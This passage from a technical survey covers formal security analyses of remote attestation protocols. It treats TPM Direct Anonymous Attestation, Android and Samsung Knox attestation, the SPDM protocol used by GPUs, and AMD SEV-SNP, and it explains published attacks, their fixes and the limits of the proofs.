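3. The TPM computes *v*, a hash of *P*, *Q*, *U*, the issuer's public key and *n*. Then it computes *w* = *u* + *vt*.
4. The TPM sends *Q*, *v* and *w* to the issuer, with an authentication code that only somebody who knows *k* can produce.
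5. The issuer checks the code and computes [*w*]*P* − [*v*]*Q*. This equals [*u* + *vt*]*P* − [*vt*]*P*, which is *U*. The issuer can now recompute the hash and compare it with *v*. A match shows that the sender knows *t*, although *t* was never sent.
6. The issuer makes a credential of three points from *Q* and its own secret key, and sends it encrypted to the endorsement key. The TPM adds a fourth point computed with *t*, and the host (the computer that contains the TPM) stores all four.

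The standard requires "a secure and authentic channel" for this exchange but doesn't specify one. The researchers therefore used the recommended methods, taking the encryption from the Trusted Computing Group (TCG), which specifies TPMs, and the authentication code from a paper that the standard cites.

To sign a message, the host multiplies the four points by a fresh random number. The result is still a valid credential, but nobody can recognise it as the old one. The TPM adds a proof that it knows the value *t* in the credential, tied to the message and the verifier's nonce. It also computes *K* = [*t*]*J*, where the host chooses the point *J*. If *J* is random each time, nobody can link two signatures. If the host derives *J* from a fixed name for the verifier, *K* stays the same, and the verifier can tell that one chip signed twice without learning which chip.

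### One leaked endorsement key

The model has 23 rules, plus rules that reveal an endorsement key, a TPM's secret *t* or the issuer's key. For the join, the results depend on whether the attacker uses them:

| Property of the join | No key has leaked | Another TPM's endorsement key has leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Aliveness | holds | holds |
| Weak agreement | holds | fails |
| Non-injective agreement | holds | fails |
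| Injective agreement | fails | fails |
| Secrecy of the credential | holds | fails |

Injective agreement fails even among honest parties, because the issuer's last message contains nothing fresh and the attacker can replay it. The other failures come from a single man-in-the-middle attack. Suppose the attacker has the endorsement key of chip A, and chip B is honest:

1. The issuer invites A to join and encrypts *n* and *k* to A's endorsement key.
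2. The attacker decrypts the message, encrypts *n* and *k* again to B's public endorsement key, and sends them to B.
3. B follows the protocol and answers with its own *Q*, *v* and *w* and a code made with *k*. The attacker passes the answer to the issuer.
4. The issuer finds the code correct, since B used the right *k*, and the proof correct, since B knows its own *t*. Nothing in the answer identifies the chip, so the issuer believes that A has joined. It encrypts the credential to A's endorsement key.
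5. The attacker decrypts the credential, reads it, encrypts it to B's key and sends it on. B completes it and finds it valid.

The issuer has now registered A, but B holds the credential, and the attacker has seen the issuer's part of it. This attack resembles Lowe's attack on the Needham-Schroeder protocol.

The attacker doesn't learn B's *t*, so it can't sign in B's name. Anyone who holds A's endorsement key could already join as A with a secret of their own, and no protocol of this kind can prevent that. But this attack also involves an honest chip. The issuer doesn't know whose key has leaked, so it can't be sure, for any join, that the chip on record is the chip that joined. Whitefield and colleagues conclude that one compromised TPM is enough to make the authentication of all of them unreliable. With billions of TPMs in use, a standard shouldn't assume that no endorsement key has ever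 leaked.

Whitefield and colleagues wrote two versions each of weak agreement and non-injective agreement. The looser version allows the property to fail if any key has leaked, and Tamarin proves it. The stricter version allows it to fail only if the leaked key belongs to a party that should be honest in this join, and Tamarin refutes it with the attack above. An analyst who checked only the looser version would have missed the flaw in the standard.

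The fix adds the TPM's public endorsement key to the hash that produces *v* in step 3 of the join, and the issuer includes the same key when it checks *v*. If the attack is tried against the fixed protocol, B hashes its own key and the issuer hashes A's, so the values differ and the issuer aborts. The attacker knows *k* and could forge a new authentication code, but a different *v* needs a different *w*, which only B can compute. Tamarin verified that the change stops both the authentication attack and the secrecy attack. The change adds nothing fresh to the issuer's last message, so the replay presumably remains possible.

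In 2008, five years before the standard came out, Michael Backes and two colleagues had already used ProVerif to find a similar attack on the older, RSA-based DAA and had proposed a similar fix.

### What happened to DAA

*Direct Anonymous Attestation in the Wild* (Casey, Chen and colleagues, 2019) lists two other weaknesses that the Tamarin model could not represent. The TPM 2.0 interface let a caller choose the curve points that the chip multiplied by its secret, which makes the secret easier to attack. The curve that TPMs used also offered about 85 bits of security, when its designers had intended 128. A symbolic model assumes that these multiplications reveal nothing about the secret, however many the attacker requests, and it does not represent the curve's size.

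The TCG changed the interface to deal with the first problem. As a result, by 2019 the current TPM specification no longer matched Mechanism 4, so the proof of the repaired scheme didn't apply to it. Members of the same group later modelled a DAA scheme down to the individual TPM 2.0 commands and found that it also needed the endorsement key in the hash.

ISO and IEC have amended the standard twice, in *Information technology — Security techniques — Anonymous digital signatures* (2021) and again under the same title (2023), without changing Mechanism 4. The 2023 amendment adds a new mechanism whose joining step resembles Mechanism 4's. The step requires a secure and authentic channel, whose construction is declared out of scope, and the new member computes a hash that contains nothing to identify its device. Whether the same attack works on the new mechanism depends on the channel the implementer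 chooses.

DAA has also seen little adoption. It was an option in WebAuthn, the web's standard for logging in without a password, but de Water searched the source code of Chromium and Firefox and found no support for it (*Remove ECDAA?*, 2020). The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the login version of DAA, was still publishing a specification for it in 2022 (*FIDO ECDAA Algorithm*).

### Replacing the chip with ideal operations

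The DAA model took a lot of work to build. Tamarin doesn't do arithmetic on curves, so the researchers had to write a separate equation for each cancellation, like the one in step 5 of the join. One equation for checking signatures would have needed 67 operators, and they had to simplify it before Tamarin could process it.

Fotiadis, Moreira-Sanchez and colleagues (2021), in *Root-of-trust abstractions for symbolic analysis*, propose to leave most of the chip's cryptography out. A root of trust is a component, such as a TPM, that everything else relies on. Since an analyst has to trust it anyway, they argue, the model can replace its internals with simple operations that do what the chip is supposed to do. They did this for nine TPM commands:

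| What a real TPM does | What the model does |
|---|---|
| A register holds one hash. Each new measurement is hashed together with the old value. | The register holds a list, and each new measurement goes on the list. |
| Memory is small, so the TPM stores keys on the host in encrypted form. | Memory is unlimited, and keys stay inside. |
| A key can be tied to a register value. The TPM compares two hashes before using it. | The TPM compares two lists. |

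They applied the method to a protocol that uses a certificate authority instead of DAA. A client gets an attestation key certified, then a TLS key, and sends a quote to a service over a TLS connection. Tamarin proved that the keys stay secret, that the parties agree on the data they exchange, and that a client in a corrupted state never passes attestation. The longest of these proofs took 2,987 steps, even with the simplified model of the chip.

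Proving that the real chip behaves like the ideal one is hard but only needs to be done once. Each application then needs its own proof, which assumes the chip is ideal. Fotiadis and colleagues gave such a proof for one application and assumed that the real chip matches the ideal one.

That broad assumption replaces the chip's internals in the model, which can hide flaws like the one in the DAA interface. The attacker also has no access to endorsement keys, so the model can't be used to analyze how one leaked key affects everyone else, and that analysis is what exposed the flaw in Mechanism 4.

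The attacker can listen to much of the traffic between the client and its TPM, but a restriction discards every trace in which the TPM receives a command the client didn't send. The proofs therefore don't cover an attacker who removes the chip and sends it commands directly. The restriction is there partly because Tamarin had trouble finishing the proofs with an ordinary private channel.

The theorem about corrupted clients assumes correct measurement, as the small protocol does. In the model, the register reaches the expected value only if the client is in a trusted state.

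Another step rests on the researchers' informal argument that storing keys on the host can't make things worse, because the attacker then has access to fewer objects. But a real host would hold encrypted keys that never appear in the model, and an attacker could copy them or put old ones back. Whether that is harmless depends on the encryption, which the model omits.

### Phones whose owner is the attacker

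A bank or a game company may want to know that its app is running unmodified on an unmodified phone. Here the likely attacker is the person holding the phone. *Symbolic Modelling of Remote Attestation Protocols for Device and App Integrity* (Aldoseri, Chothia and colleagues, 2023) uses Tamarin to analyse the systems Android phones offer for this: Google's SafetyNet, Samsung's Knox attestation (versions 2 and 3) and Android Key Attestation.

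A phone's processor has a "secure world", a TEE that runs a few trusted programs and holds the attestation key. Ordinary apps run outside it, under Android. In SafetyNet and Knox, the app fetches a nonce from its developer's server and passes it to the secure world, which returns a signed report. The developer's server has Google's or Samsung's attestation server check the report, and acts on the verdict.

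The attacker in the model can own any number of phones. It can take full control of Android on a phone ("rooting" it), alter apps, install its own, and talk to the developer's server. But it can root a phone only by unlocking it at startup, which wipes the phone and leaves a mark that the secure world can detect. It can't root a running phone or extract keys from the secure world. Aldoseri and colleagues call these limits strong assumptions that may not always hold, but adopt them because the vendors' designs depend on them.

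The analysis covered four properties. Integrity means that if the verdict is valid, the app is genuine and the phone has not been tampered with. Secrecy means that the attacker never obtains a report before the server accepts it. This matters because the server treats whoever presents a valid report as a valid phone. Uniqueness rules out replayed reports, and recentness rules out reports collected in advance.

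| System | Integrity | Secrecy | Uniqueness | Recentness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyNet, software only | fails | fails | holds | holds |
| SafetyNet with hardware | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| Knox V2 | fails | fails | holds | holds |
| Knox V3 | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| Key Attestation, used as Google advised | holds | holds | holds | fails |

Researchers already knew how to defeat the software-only SafetyNet, so its failure is a useful check on the model. The failure of Knox V2 was new. Its report contains the nonce and the phone's status but doesn't identify the app that asked for it. An attacker with one rooted phone and one clean phone can exploit this with a relay attack:

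1. The altered app on the rooted phone asks the developer's server for a nonce.
2. The server sends nonce *n* to the rooted phone.
3. The rooted phone's own secure world would report the tampering, so the attacker doesn't use it. It forwards *n* to an app of its own on the clean phone.
4. That app passes *n* to the clean phone's secure world and requests a report.
5. The secure world signs a report containing *n* and the status "valid", and returns it to the attacker's app.
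6. The attacker's app sends the report to the rooted phone.
7. The rooted phone presents it to the developer's server.
8. The developer's server forwards it to Samsung's attestation server, which finds the signature genuine and the status valid.
9. The developer's server trusts the rooted phone and sends it whatever it was protecting.

Every check passes, and every statement in the report is true, but of the wrong phone. The nonce is no help because it shows when the secure world signed, not where. (The same problem returns with attested TLS connections.)

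Knox V3 adds the app's name and signature to the report. The attacker's app on the clean phone would now get a report that identifies it as the attacker's. On the rooted phone, the attacker can put any name in the report, but the status will be "invalid". The attacker therefore can't get a report with both the genuine app's name and a valid status. This defence relies on the assumption about rooting. An attacker who could take over a clean phone while the genuine app was running might take that app's report, and the proof for V3 doesn't cover that attacker.

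In Key Attestation, the secure world creates a key pair and a certificate describing the phone and the app. The certificate can include a nonce, but Google's recommended procedure left it out. The certificate also carries a date, but the date comes from Android's clock, which the attacker can set. An attacker could therefore obtain a certificate while the phone was healthy and present it much later, as in the preplay attack against a predictable nonce. When Aldoseri and colleagues added the nonce to the procedure, recentness held.

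They also used the corrected version to build a system that protects part of an app's code. The developer keeps that code on a server and sends it to a phone only after attestation, encrypted to the key that the phone has just attested. This is the remedy suggested for the hospital's notes. Tamarin proved that the code stays secret even if the attacker reads and alters all the network traffic. Like the other proofs, this one doesn't hold against an attacker who can root a running phone. The whole exchange took 2.74 seconds on average on a Samsung phone.

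The researchers told Samsung about the relay in August 2020. Samsung agreed that the attack was possible in theory, said V3 fixed it, and asked for a working demonstration. A demonstration required Samsung's development kit, which only partners can get, and Samsung wouldn't offer the researchers a partner agreement, so they never tried the attack on real phones. Samsung later told them it was retiring V2 and that phones with Android 13, released in August 2022, can use only V3. Google accepted the report on Key Attestation in November 2021 and said it would correct its documentation. It has since announced the end of SafetyNet, and the editors of WebAuthn have marked SafetyNet attestation as deprecated, as emlun records in *[webauthn] new commits pushed by emlun*.

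## SPDM, the protocol that attests GPUs: proved in parts, broken as a whole

GPUs attest themselves with the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a much larger protocol than those of the phone systems, which each have one main exchange. SPDM also sets up encrypted sessions, in any of three ways. *Formal Analysis of SPDM* (Cremers, Dax and Naska, 2023) used Tamarin to prove the main properties of each way separately. *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication* (2024), by the same researchers, put all three into one model. Tamarin then found an attack on the combination, in which somebody who holds no keys passes as an authenticated partner.

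### What SPDM does

DMTF, an industry body whose members include AMD, Intel, NVIDIA and Google, develops SPDM so that the components of a computer can check one another and encrypt the traffic between them. A processor can use SPDM to find out what firmware a graphics card or a disk is running before sending it any data. The component that starts the exchange is called the Requester, and the one that answers is called the Responder. In an attestation, the Responder is the attester, and the Requester either acts as the verifier or passes the evidence on to one.

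The manufacturer first installs keys in the device. After that, a conversation has up to three phases:

1. **Negotiation.** The two devices agree on a version of SPDM, on optional features and on cryptographic algorithms.
2. **Optional requests.** The Requester can fetch the Responder's certificates, challenge it to sign a nonce, or ask for measurements. SPDM doesn't prescribe what a measurement contains. It is usually something like a hash of the firmware or the configuration, and the Responder can sign it if both devices support signatures.
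3. **Session.** The devices agree on keys, exchange encrypted data, and replace the keys from time to time. They can have several sessions open at once.

A session starts with a key exchange in one of three modes. The choice depends on what the devices already hold:

| Mode | What the devices hold beforehand | Source of the session keys | How the Requester proves its identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates | Certificates from an authority both trust | Diffie-Hellman | A signature, if the Responder asks for one |
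| Pre-shared public keys | Each other's public keys | Diffie-Hellman | A signature, if the Responder asks for one |
| Pre-shared symmetric key (PSK) | The same secret key | The secret key | By knowing the secret key |

In a Diffie-Hellman exchange, each side picks a secret number and sends a value computed from it. Both sides can then compute the same shared secret, but an eavesdropper can't.

In certificate mode, the Requester sends a `KEY_EXCHANGE` message with a nonce and its Diffie-Hellman value. The Responder replies with its own nonce and value and a signature over the transcript, the record of the messages so far. Both sides then derive a pair of "finished keys" and a handshake secret, which encrypts the rest of the setup in some modes. The Requester ends the exchange with a `FINISH` message containing an HMAC, a check value that only a holder of the finished key can compute. If the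 Responder requires the Requester to prove its identity, the message also contains a signature.

PSK mode has matching messages, `PSK_EXCHANGE` and `PSK_FINISH`, but no signatures. Every key comes from the secret that the two devices share, so a correct HMAC in `PSK_FINISH` proves the Requester's identity by showing that it has that secret. In certificate mode, the HMAC confirms only that both sides saw the same messages, not who they are.

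### The link between a virtual machine and its GPU

According to Gu and colleagues, the Requester on an NVIDIA H100 is NVIDIA's driver inside the confidential virtual machine, and the Responder runs on a small control processor in the GPU. The two sides derive 44 keys from the session's master secret, 32 of them for the engines that copy data into and out of the GPU's protected memory.

They set up the session before the GPU's main control firmware starts because the processor encrypts every later boot command, according to an answer in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Why SPDM session must be established before GSP-RM boots*. After the boot, the verifier uses SPDM again to authenticate the GPU and check its measurements. Asad and Grunseid write that on the newer B200, encryption also covers NVLink, the connection between GPUs.

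The hospital from the first example never talks to the GPU directly. It checks the virtual machine and relies on the driver there to handle the GPU properly, which is why Intel recommends evidence from both the virtual machine and the GPU over evidence from the GPU alone. But an attacker who sat between the driver and the GPU and held the session keys could read the patient notes even if the processor and the GPU both produced genuine evidence.

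### Four models, each proved separately

When Cremers and colleagues began, the only public security analysis of SPDM was a three-page section in a DMTF white paper, which listed mitigations such as "stronger authentication schemes". SPDM borrows much of its design from TLS 1.3, which researchers had studied intensively, but none of the TLS proofs carried over because SPDM handles transcripts and message order so differently.

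The order of messages also made SPDM hard for Tamarin. A Requester can ask for the same certificate repeatedly, open new sessions while others are running, and update keys any number of times. Each of these is a loop, which can keep Tamarin's backward search from ending. Cremers and colleagues therefore split the protocol into four models, one for attestation and one for each mode of key exchange. Each model had 22 to 41 rules and 11 to 23 lemmas, and the longest proof took 53 steps.

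Across the four models, Cremers and colleagues proved that:

- the Requester is talking to the Responder it thinks it is talking to;
- measurements arrive as the Responder sent them;
- both sides authenticate each other when the mode calls for it;
- the attacker never learns the handshake secret.

The measurement lemma is a one-way property like `agreement` in the small protocol, and it also does not show whether the measurements describe the firmware correctly.

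The researchers acknowledged that they had not analysed how the modes interact. A device can support all three, and general-purpose software such as the Linux kernel is likely to support more than one.

### The attack on the whole protocol

The combined model has 71 rules, slightly more than the 63 in a well-known Tamarin model of TLS 1.3. Cremers and colleagues expected it to be secure but hard to prove. They were working on the lemma for mutual authentication in PSK mode when one branch of the search ended in an attack. The attacker in this run controls the network but has no keys or certificates:

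1. The attacker negotiates with a Responder and sends `KEY_EXCHANGE` with a Diffie-Hellman value of its own. Anyone may do this.
2. The Responder answers. It derives a handshake secret and finished keys from the Diffie-Hellman exchange and stores them. The attacker derives the same ones. So far, both have followed the rules of certificate mode.
3. The attacker now sends `PSK_FINISH` where `FINISH` should come. It computes the HMAC with the finished key and encrypts the message with the handshake secret.
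4. The Responder decrypts the message with its stored handshake secret. To check the HMAC, it puts together the transcript that belongs to PSK mode. No `PSK_EXCHANGE` took place, so the entries for that message and its reply are empty. The attacker left the same entries empty, and the HMAC is correct.
5. The Responder treats this as proof that the Requester knows the pre-shared key. It opens a mutually authenticated session, and the attacker holds all the session keys.

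Without step 3, the attacker could still open an ordinary certificate session, in which the Responder doesn't authenticate the Requester. If the Responder required the Requester to authenticate, the attacker would need a signature that it can't make. Switching modes lets the attacker skip the signature, and the Responder still treats it as authenticated.

### Why the separate models could not contain it

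The reason is easiest to see in the rules. Much simplified, four of the Responder's rules look like this, where `kdf` is the function that derives keys from the pre-shared key *k*:

```
Cert_exchange:  [ In(...) ]                -->  [ Handshake(dh_secret) ]
PSK_exchange:   [ In(...), !Psk(k) ]       -->  [ Handshake(kdf(k)) ]
Cert_finish:    [ In(...), Handshake(s) ]  -->  [ Session(s) ]
PSK_finish:     [ In(...), Handshake(s) ]  -->  [ MutualSession(s) ]
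```

The `Handshake` fact holds a secret but does not record which mode produced it. To prove mutual authentication in PSK mode, Tamarin starts from `PSK_finish` and works out which rules could have produced the `Handshake` fact that `PSK_finish` consumed.

In the model with only PSK mode, the only possible source is `PSK_exchange`. The secret comes from *k*, which the attacker doesn't know, so the attacker can't have computed the HMAC and the proof succeeds. The model with only certificate mode has no `PSK_finish` rule, so the attack can't occur. In the combined model, `Cert_exchange` is a second possible source, and it leads to a secret that the attacker knows from taking part in the exchange.

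The 2023 proofs were therefore correct, but they apply only to devices that support a single mode. Analyzing any one of the four models more carefully would not have revealed the attack.

A single model of all the modes could still have missed the attack. In ProVerif, an analyst normally writes each party as a process, a sequence of steps, and would naturally write the Responder's PSK mode as "receive `PSK_EXCHANGE`, then receive `PSK_FINISH`". That description excludes a `PSK_FINISH` after a `KEY_EXCHANGE`, so the tool would have proved the protocol secure. Cremers and colleagues instead wrote one rule for each transition that the standard permits. They suggest rechecking published models of other large protocols, such as those for payment cards and Bluetooth, for transitions that real devices allow but the models exclude.

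### Why existing theorems could not combine the proofs

Some theorems show that parts of a protocol proved secure separately are also secure together, under conditions that prevent the attacker from using anything from one part in another. One of them, by Ciobâcă and Cortier, requires that the parts have no cryptographic operations in common. SPDM fails this condition because it uses encryption, hashing and HMACs in several modes. Other theorems hold only for simpler kinds of models, and at least one of these theorems excludes the equations that Tamarin needs for Diffie-Hellman.

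SPDM's modes also share state, including long-term keys, session secrets and transcripts. This is a more basic obstacle because the attack creates a secret in one mode and uses it in another, so a theorem that covered SPDM 1.2 as it stood would have been false.

Designers can make such proofs easier with "domain separation", which means adding a label to each key's derivation so that keys for different purposes can't coincide. TLS 1.3 does this consistently. SPDM achieves something similar less directly, because the transcripts that go into its keys differ between modes. That difference is so deep in the transcripts that the researchers had to add labels to the model to help Tamarin find it. Labels in the derivation wouldn't have prevented this attack, though, because the Responder derived its key correctly in certificate mode and then used it in PSK mode without checking where it came from.

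Tamarin has no built-in way to reuse a proof from one model in another, so the researchers had to redo the earlier proofs in the larger model. Combining SPDM with other protocols raises the same difficulty. *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, proposes a standard format for attesting an Intel virtual machine and its GPU together. The verifier must establish that the two are bound to each other, and it releases secrets only if every component passes. PAL\*M's model treats the GPU and the virtual machine as one trusted unit, which assumes that the link between them is secure. The protocols of Omega, a system for attesting AI agents, were verified in separate models.

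### From the model to the code, and the repair

A counterexample in a model might be a modelling mistake, so Cremers and colleagues tried the attack on libspdm, DMTF's reference implementation of SPDM. In its emulator, they changed the Requester to call the function for `PSK_FINISH` instead of the one for `FINISH`, and left the Responder unchanged. The Responder accepted the message, and the two sides went on to exchange encrypted data. Every version they checked, from 1.0.0 in 2021 to 2.3.1 in January 2023, had the flaw, as did an implementation in Rust. The researchers didn't test physical devices.

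DMTF confirmed the flaw and released a patch about two months after the report. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists the flaw as CVE-2023-31127. OSV's *CVE-2023-31127* (2023) rates its severity 9.0 out of 10, or "critical", and lists libspdm 2.3.2 as the first repaired version. The score assumes an attacker who can reach the device from the same or a neighbouring network.

According to NIST's *CVE-2023-31127 Detail*, only the code was wrong and the SPDM specification "does not contain this vulnerability", but Cremers and colleagues maintain that the standard permitted the attack. The standard described messages and the conditions for sending them but never set out which sequences of messages were allowed, and they found nothing in it that ruled out the sequence used in the attack. DMTF has since added text to the specification requiring the Responder to check the mode before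 it accepts a finish message, which makes the researchers' reading the more convincing one.

The fix reuses a true-or-false variable in libspdm, `use_psk`, which the Requester already used to choose a mode. The Responder now checks it too, and rejects `PSK_FINISH` if the session began with `KEY_EXCHANGE`, and `FINISH` if it began with `PSK_EXCHANGE`. The equivalent change to the four rules above adds the mode as a second entry in the `Handshake` fact. Since the variable has only two values, it can't distinguish certificates from pre-shared public keys. Cremers and colleagues recommend storing the exact mode, partly because some devices may keep certificates from earlier connections, which could allow a similar switch between those two modes.

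The researchers added the repair to the model and proved all the main properties for the protocol as a whole. The 42 lemmas are 13 security properties, 14 helper lemmas, and 15 executability checks. The longest proof has 261 steps. Verifying the main properties and their helper lemmas took less than three hours on a computing cluster, but the modelling and proofs took three to four person-months.

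The attacker in these proofs controls the network and can trick the certificate authority into certifying a false key for an honest device, but can't steal a device's real key. The proofs also leave out the messages that SPDM lets each vendor define, and Cremers and colleagues warn that one badly designed vendor message could undo most of the guarantees. NVIDIA's driver appears to use such messages, judging by the name of a file it includes.

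The newest version of DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) is 1.4.0, released in May 2025. DMTF still maintains version 1.2, which the researchers analysed, and issued 1.2.4 that October. In February 2026 the specifications became an international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026). According to PQShield's *Post-quantum security in platform management*, version 1.4 is the first to support algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers, for both authentication and key exchange. The new key exchange works differently from Diffie-Hellman, so the proof for version 1.2 doesn't extend to it.

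### Whether the attack touched AI GPUs

The vulnerability probably didn't affect NVIDIA's GPUs. According to NIST, a Responder is vulnerable only if it supports both Diffie-Hellman and pre-shared key (PSK) sessions and requires mutual authentication. NVIDIA's driver does not use PSK mode. NVIDIA's *SPDM Object Module*, part of the driver's published source code from 2022–2024, sets the maximum number of PSK sessions to zero, and a comment describes the settings as "only DHE sessions as allowed, not PSK sessions" (DHE sessions use Diffie-Hellman). The driver also fetches the GPU's certificates before it starts the session, so the link runs in certificate mode.

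The module doesn't specify a version of SPDM, but the version must be 1.1 or later because 1.0 had no key exchange, according to the feature list in DMTF's *libspdm*. The attack worked on versions 1.1 to 1.2.1, so using version 1.1 or later wouldn't by itself have protected the GPUs.

The driver's settings don't fully settle whether the GPU is vulnerable, because the attack is on the Responder and an attacker would write their own Requester instead of using NVIDIA's. The attack depends on whether the GPU's firmware accepts PSK sessions, and that firmware is closed source.

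Even if it did, the attack would probably not expose the hospital's notes. It deceives a device about who is using it, whereas the hospital needs assurance that the driver is talking to a genuine GPU. The driver is a Requester, and the flaw doesn't affect Requesters. The server's owner also wouldn't gain much by passing as an authorised user, since the owner can already detach the GPU and assign it to another virtual machine.

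NVIDIA's network hardware for AI servers is a simpler case. NVIDIA uses SPDM 1.1 to attest its recent ConnectX network cards and NVLink 6 switch. The commands NVIDIA (2025) lists for device attestation cover certificates, challenges and measurements but not key exchange, so an attacker has no session to hijack.

The driver's code departs from the Tamarin models in how it checks certificates. In the models, a Requester accepts only certificates that the root authority has signed. NVIDIA's driver replaces libspdm's certificate check with a function that always returns "true", with a comment that the verifier is responsible for the check. According to another comment, the driver validates the certificates when it fetches them, but that code is in a different file. The driver also requests no measurements during the key exchange. If the real check happens only when the verifier runs, the driver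 has already agreed on keys with whatever answered it. The later check would then have to show that the GPU with the valid certificate is also the device that holds those keys, and the SPDM proofs don't cover that order of events.

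## AMD SEV-SNP: attestation reports from confidential virtual machines

SPDM protects the link between a GPU and its driver, but the driver runs inside a confidential virtual machine, which needs its own attestation. SEV-SNP provides this on AMD's server processors. Paradžik, Derek and Horvat used Tamarin to examine the commands and messages involved in *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP Software Interface* (2024). Most of the properties they tested held, and the failures all involve live migration, in which a cloud provider moves a running virtual machine to another server.

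### How a virtual machine gets its report

AMD's processors contain a small Secure Processor, which runs its own firmware and holds the keys. To start a virtual machine (a "guest"), the hypervisor sends commands to this firmware, which measures the guest's initial memory and puts a set of communication keys into it. The hypervisor never sees these communication keys because the guest's memory is encrypted (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, *AMD SEV-SNP*, 2026).

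The guest has no direct line to the firmware, so it sends encrypted messages through the hypervisor. It gets its quote, which AMD calls an attestation report, like this:

1. The guest chooses 64 bytes to include in the report. For the hospital, these could be a hash of the hospital's nonce and the guest's public key.
2. The guest encrypts its request with a communication key and a message counter, and hands it to the hypervisor. On Linux, a program starts this step with a call named `SNP_GET_REPORT`, described in the Linux kernel documentation's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*.
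3. The hypervisor passes the request to the firmware. It can delay or drop the request, but it can't read or change it.
4. The firmware decrypts the request and checks the counter. It then signs a report containing the 64 bytes, the guest's measurement and policy, an identifier for the chip, and the version of the firmware.
5. The firmware encrypts the report and returns it the same way.

The firmware normally signs with the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), which it derives from a secret unique to the chip and from the firmware's version numbers. Old firmware can't compute the key for a newer version, so a verifier can tell from the signature whether the firmware is up to date. Two AMD certificates link the VCEK to AMD's root. Cloud providers can also use a key derived from a seed that AMD keeps for each provider. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of confidential virtual machines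 in public clouds, reports come with a provider identifier when signed with that key and a chip identifier when signed with the VCEK.

AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) sets out which of a guest's keys move with it to another server:

| Key | Purpose | Moves with the guest? |
|---|---|---|
| Memory encryption key | Encrypts the guest's memory while it runs | No |
| Offline encryption key | Encrypts memory pages while the guest is stored or in transit | Yes |
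| Communication keys | Protect messages between guest and firmware | Yes |
| Root key | Source of further keys that the guest can request, for example to encrypt stored data | Yes |
| VCEK | Signs attestation reports | No |

### Moving a running guest

In older versions of SEV, the firmware itself checked that a guest was migrating to a genuine AMD machine. Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019) showed in *Insecure Until Proven Updated* that an attacker with the private key of any one genuine chip could pose as a valid destination and decrypt a guest sent to it, provided the guest's policy allowed migration.

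SEV-SNP gives the job to a migration agent, which is another confidential virtual machine on the same server. A migration works as follows:

1. The firmware encrypts the guest's memory pages with the offline key, and the hypervisor stores them.
2. The agent asks the firmware for the guest's context, which includes its keys, message counters, policy and measurement.
3. The agent sends the context to an agent on the destination server.
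4. The second agent passes the context to the firmware there. The hypervisor loads the encrypted pages, and the guest continues where it stopped.

AMD makes the migration agent responsible for "enforcing the guest migration policy" but does not define such a policy. How the agents transfer and protect the guest's context is also "outside the scope" of the specification. A guest's owner can forbid migration in the policy that the firmware attaches to the guest at launch.

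### What Tamarin proved

In an earlier form of SEV, only the owner of a guest virtual machine could meaningfully attest it. Antonino, Derek and Wołoszyn (2023), in *Flexible remote attestation of pre-SNP SEV VMs using SGX enclaves*, let an Intel enclave act as the owner and vouch for the guest to everyone else. They verified the design in Tamarin and used it to produce signed records that tie a machine-learning model to the data and technique used to build it. SEV-SNP lets any third party attest a guest directly, but its interface differs so much from the older one that results about one don't carry over to the other.

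Paradžik and colleagues worked from the September 2023 version of AMD's specification and consulted published code where the text was unclear. Their model has 43 rules and consists of five state machines: the guest, its owner, the migration agent, the firmware as it launches guests, and the firmware as it serves running guests. The hypervisor has no state machine because it is the attacker, which can start any number of guests and issue commands in any order.

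A guest can request reports, and the hypervisor can store and reload the guest, any number of times. To keep Tamarin from getting stuck in these loops, the researchers stored the firmware's record of an agent in a persistent fact with a fresh "pointer". An update creates a new fact with a new pointer, and restrictions forbid any rule from reading the old fact afterwards. They also needed 58 helper lemmas, one of which is that a guest's message counter is always even.

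AMD's specification contains no security properties to prove. An AMD white paper lists threats, but they concern attacks on memory that the model leaves out. The researchers therefore wrote 42 security properties of their own. Helper lemmas, executability checks and one sources lemma bring the total to 114 lemmas, which Tamarin processed in about six hours.

All 13 secrecy properties hold. They cover every key in the model, and each specifies which other leaks would expose its key. For example, a key that the guest derives from its agent's root key stays secret unless the attacker gets that root key, the guest's communication key, its offline key, or the communication key of one of the two agents.

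The five freshness properties also hold. The hardest concerns encrypted messages between guest and firmware, which are unsafe if two different messages use the same key and counter value. The model gives the attacker the contents of any message encrypted that way. A hypervisor could try to cause a repeat by saving a copy of the guest, letting the guest continue running, and then loading the old copy with its old counter. The firmware prevents this by keeping an authentication tag for the latest copy. When the researchers removed the tag check from the model, Tamarin found the attack. Other freshness proofs show that an owner never accepts an outdated report and that two guests never receive the same derived key. One of the derived-key proofs took 17,825 steps, compared with 261 for the longest proof about SPDM.

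Of the 18 authentication properties, 14 hold. If the guest's policy forbids migration, the guest and the firmware always agree on their messages and on the chip they are running on. The firmware and the migration agent also agree on their messages. The four failures occur only when migration is allowed, as does a fifth failure, in a property of the report itself.

### A request from one server, answered on another

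Suppose the hospital's guest starts on server A, and the provider also has a server B. The attacker controls the hypervisors on both:

1. The firmware on A launches the guest.
2. The guest encrypts a request for a report and gives it to the hypervisor, which holds it back.
3. The hypervisor has the firmware on A store the guest, and the agents transfer its context to B.
4. The firmware on B imports the context and resumes the guest.
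5. The hypervisor on B delivers the old request. The firmware there has the right communication key and the right counter value, since both came with the guest, so it accepts the request.
6. The firmware on B signs a report with B's chip identifier and firmware version.
7. The hospital verifies the report and concludes that the guest was on B when it asked for it.

The cryptography is intact and both agents have followed AMD's specification, but the request contains nothing that ties it to server A. The four authentication failures have the same cause. In each, a different message passes from one server to the other: a request for a report, a request for a derived key, or the response to one of these requests.

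The property that fails differs from one that holds by a single variable. Much simplified, and without the exceptions for leaked keys, the two look like this:

```
Fails:  Verified(chip, data) @i
          ==> Ex #j. Requested(chip, data) @j & j < i

Holds:  Verified(chip, data) @i
          ==> Ex other #j. Requested(other, data) @j & j < i
```

In the version that holds, a genuine guest with the right configuration requested the report, but possibly on another chip. The hospital can therefore rely on the measurement and the 64 bytes, including the guest's public key, but not on the chip identifier or firmware version as a description of where the guest was running.

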